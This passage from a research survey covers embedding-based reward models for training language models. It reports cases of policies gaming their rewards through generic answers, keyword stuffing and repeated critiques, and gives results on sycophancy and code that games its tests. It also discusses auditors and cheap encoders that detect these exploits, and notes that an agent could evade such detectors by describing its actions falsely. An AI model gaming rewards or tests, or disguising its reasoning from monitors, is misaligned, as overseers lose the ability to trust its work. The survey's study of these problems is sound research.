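|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.9% | 53.2% | 37.8% |
| ROUGE-L | 8.8% | 40.7% | 41.7% |
| BERTScore | 6.5% | 47.9% | 41.5% |
| PrefBERT | 65.4% | 70.7% | 51.0% |

Under BERTScore, the smaller policy's success rate fell by more than four fifths. The larger policy lost about five points according to GPT-4 but gained slightly according to human judges, so the evidence that BERTScore harmed it is much weaker. Li and colleagues found that the larger policies trained on BERTScore and ROUGE-L often gave generic answers. When asked to categorise three AI technologies, for example, they defined each one instead. Training on ROUGE-L also raised the share of repeated word pairs from 4.7% to 8.6%, while under BERTScore it stayed at about 4.6%.

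Li and colleagues suggest that the two rewards varied too little for the policy to learn much from them. That can't fully explain the results, because GRPO magnifies small differences within a group. A preference for generic text would also fit the results, although the arithmetic above is exact only when the reward compares one vector per answer.

Copying is a risk when the policy can see the text it has to resemble. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) trained a model to rewrite sentences to make them harder to translate. To discourage reward hacking, it added a reward for staying close to the original in meaning. In early versions, this reward kept rising as cosine similarity approached 1, which pushed the model towards near-copies. The final version adds 0.5 for any similarity of at least 0.70 and subtracts 0.5 otherwise, which removes the incentive to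 copy. However, the negated sentences in Cao's example all scored at least 0.93, so a rewrite could reverse the meaning and still earn the full similarity reward.

Keyword stuffing appears when a reward counts how much of the reference an answer covers and doesn't penalise extra material. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a video, with a reward that used no embeddings and only matched the model's words against a list. The model learned to write long lists of emotion words, and the researchers had to add penalties for length.

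Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They trained judges to write critiques like those of human annotators, and first rewarded recall, the share of the human's points that the judge also made. The judge learned to produce huge numbers of critiques, which raised its reward and lowered its benchmark results. They switched to F1, which also penalises irrelevant points, but after longer training the judge repeated identical critiques and the reward rose again. An LLM, GPT-5-mini, computed the similarity between critiques, so the episode isn't evidence about embeddings. It does show that a human reference gives little protection against exploitation when matches are counted carelessly.

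An embedding-based reward can also be exploited. Han and colleagues' reward matches each cue from the reference to the most similar clause in the policy's reasoning. Adding a clause can improve a cue's best match but never worsen it, so a policy could raise its reward by listing every expression and tone of voice it can generate.

Clear measurements of a policy gaming a cosine reward are rare. This may be more because few researchers have trained policies on such rewards and checked the results independently than because the rewards are robust.

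### Detecting exploits from internal representations

A reward model's score can be exploited, but the kind of internal vector used to compute it can also help detect the exploit. The model reduces its vector to one number, so a good answer and an exploit can get the same score even when their vectors differ. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found such a difference in the policy's own internal vectors. Two exploits, or two normal answers, had much more similar vectors than an exploit and a normal answer did.

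Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, used a frozen reward model's internal vectors to protect training from exploits. They trained one model, the "hacker", to get high scores from the reward model, and a small network, the "auditor", to tell the hacker's exploits from good answers using these vectors. The hacker also earned reward for evading the auditor, so the auditor had to keep up with new exploits. The researchers then froze the auditor and trained a new policy on the reward multiplied by a power of the auditor's estimated probability that the answer was genuine.

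These results are for Llama 3.1 8B. The third column shows the effect of retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers instead of using the auditor.

| Measure | Starting model | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Code that games its tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
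| Code that passes held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The auditor removed most of the sycophancy and extra length that ordinary training had added, and the policy's code still improved. This is stronger evidence than a test on fixed pairs, because the policy was training against the auditor's estimates as well as the reward. But the policy still gamed the tests almost five times as often as the starting model. Training the auditor also required good answers that the researchers had checked against a separate measure for each task, and open-ended requests may have no such measure.

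Detecting exploits can be very cheap. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained an encoder with 14 million parameters on a laptop for 15 hours. The encoder produced embeddings of records of AI agents working on computer tasks, including some agents that had exploited flaws in the tasks' checks. A simple classifier on these embeddings reached an AUC of 0.947, against 0.951 for an LLM judge. At a 5% false positive rate, the classifier caught 83% of the exploits and the judge 71%. Belenky and colleagues estimate that the judge costs about a cent per record and the encoder about a ten-thousandth of a cent, though the first figure is a list price and the second covers only electricity.

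Much of this performance depended on the agents' written reasoning about their work. Removing that reasoning lowered the encoder's AUC to 0.621, not far above the 0.5 of guessing. A second encoder trained without the reasoning reached 0.763, while LLM judges on the original benchmark still reached 0.917 without it. If developers used such an encoder in training, the policy could probably lower its risk of detection by describing its actions differently, because even a false description can change the embedding.

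### The embedding or the reference answer

Most tests of embedding-based rewards replace an LLM judge with an encoder, but they often also add a reference answer that the judge didn't have, so any gain in robustness could come from either change. In Pappone and colleagues' experiment, for example, it isn't clear whether the LLM judge saw the tutors' explanations.

*Echo-N1* (2025), a paper on training models for emotional conversation, compared two ways of using a reward model called WorldPM, which either scored each answer by itself or estimated the probability that the answer was better than a fixed reference answer. Reward hacking began after about 3,000 training samples without the reference and about 4,000 with it, so the reference seems to have delayed the exploitation without preventing it. Some of the delay may have come from the change of scale, since a probability can't exceed 1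 and the reward model's raw score has no such limit.

An LLM judge can be fooled even when it has the reference answer. Zhao and colleagues' policy did this by writing only an opening phrase. An embedding-based reward should resist this exploit better, because such a phrase would probably have low similarity to a full solution, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test one.

Li and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the references fixed and changing the similarity measure. PrefBERT did far better than BERTScore, so how a reward uses a reference can matter a lot. However, none of their rewards was an LLM judge with access to the reference. Han and colleagues gave an LLM judge and an encoder the same cues, and the encoder led to slightly better results. But they measured final accuracy, not how far each policy had gamed its reward.

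Some embedding-based rewards need no reference. In *Silence the Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a policy write a group of answers to each problem and rewarded those whose final internal vectors lay closest to the group's centre. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way reached 82.3% on GSM8K, compared with 72.1% when GPT-4o supplied the rewards. The baselines may have been weak, because training with rule-based rewards left a 1.7-billion-parameter model less accurate on MATH than a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

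The method assumes that correct answers cluster together and wrong ones scatter. In the main demonstration, more than 90% of the answers were correct, so the centre was bound to lie among them. If most of the answers to a hard problem share a mistake, the centre will lie near those answers and training will reinforce the mistake. This is a weakness of voting in general, and measuring agreement with embeddings doesn't remove it.

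No published experiment appears to settle whether the protection comes from the encoder or the reference answers. Such an experiment would need to train one copy of a policy against an encoder and another against an LLM judge, give the encoder and the judge the same reference answers, and check the results with an answer key or human graders throughout training. If both policies began gaming their rewards at about the same time, any robustness would be due mostly to the reference answers. If the policy trained against the encoder began much later, that would be the first direct evidence that embeddings themselves make a reward harder to exploit.
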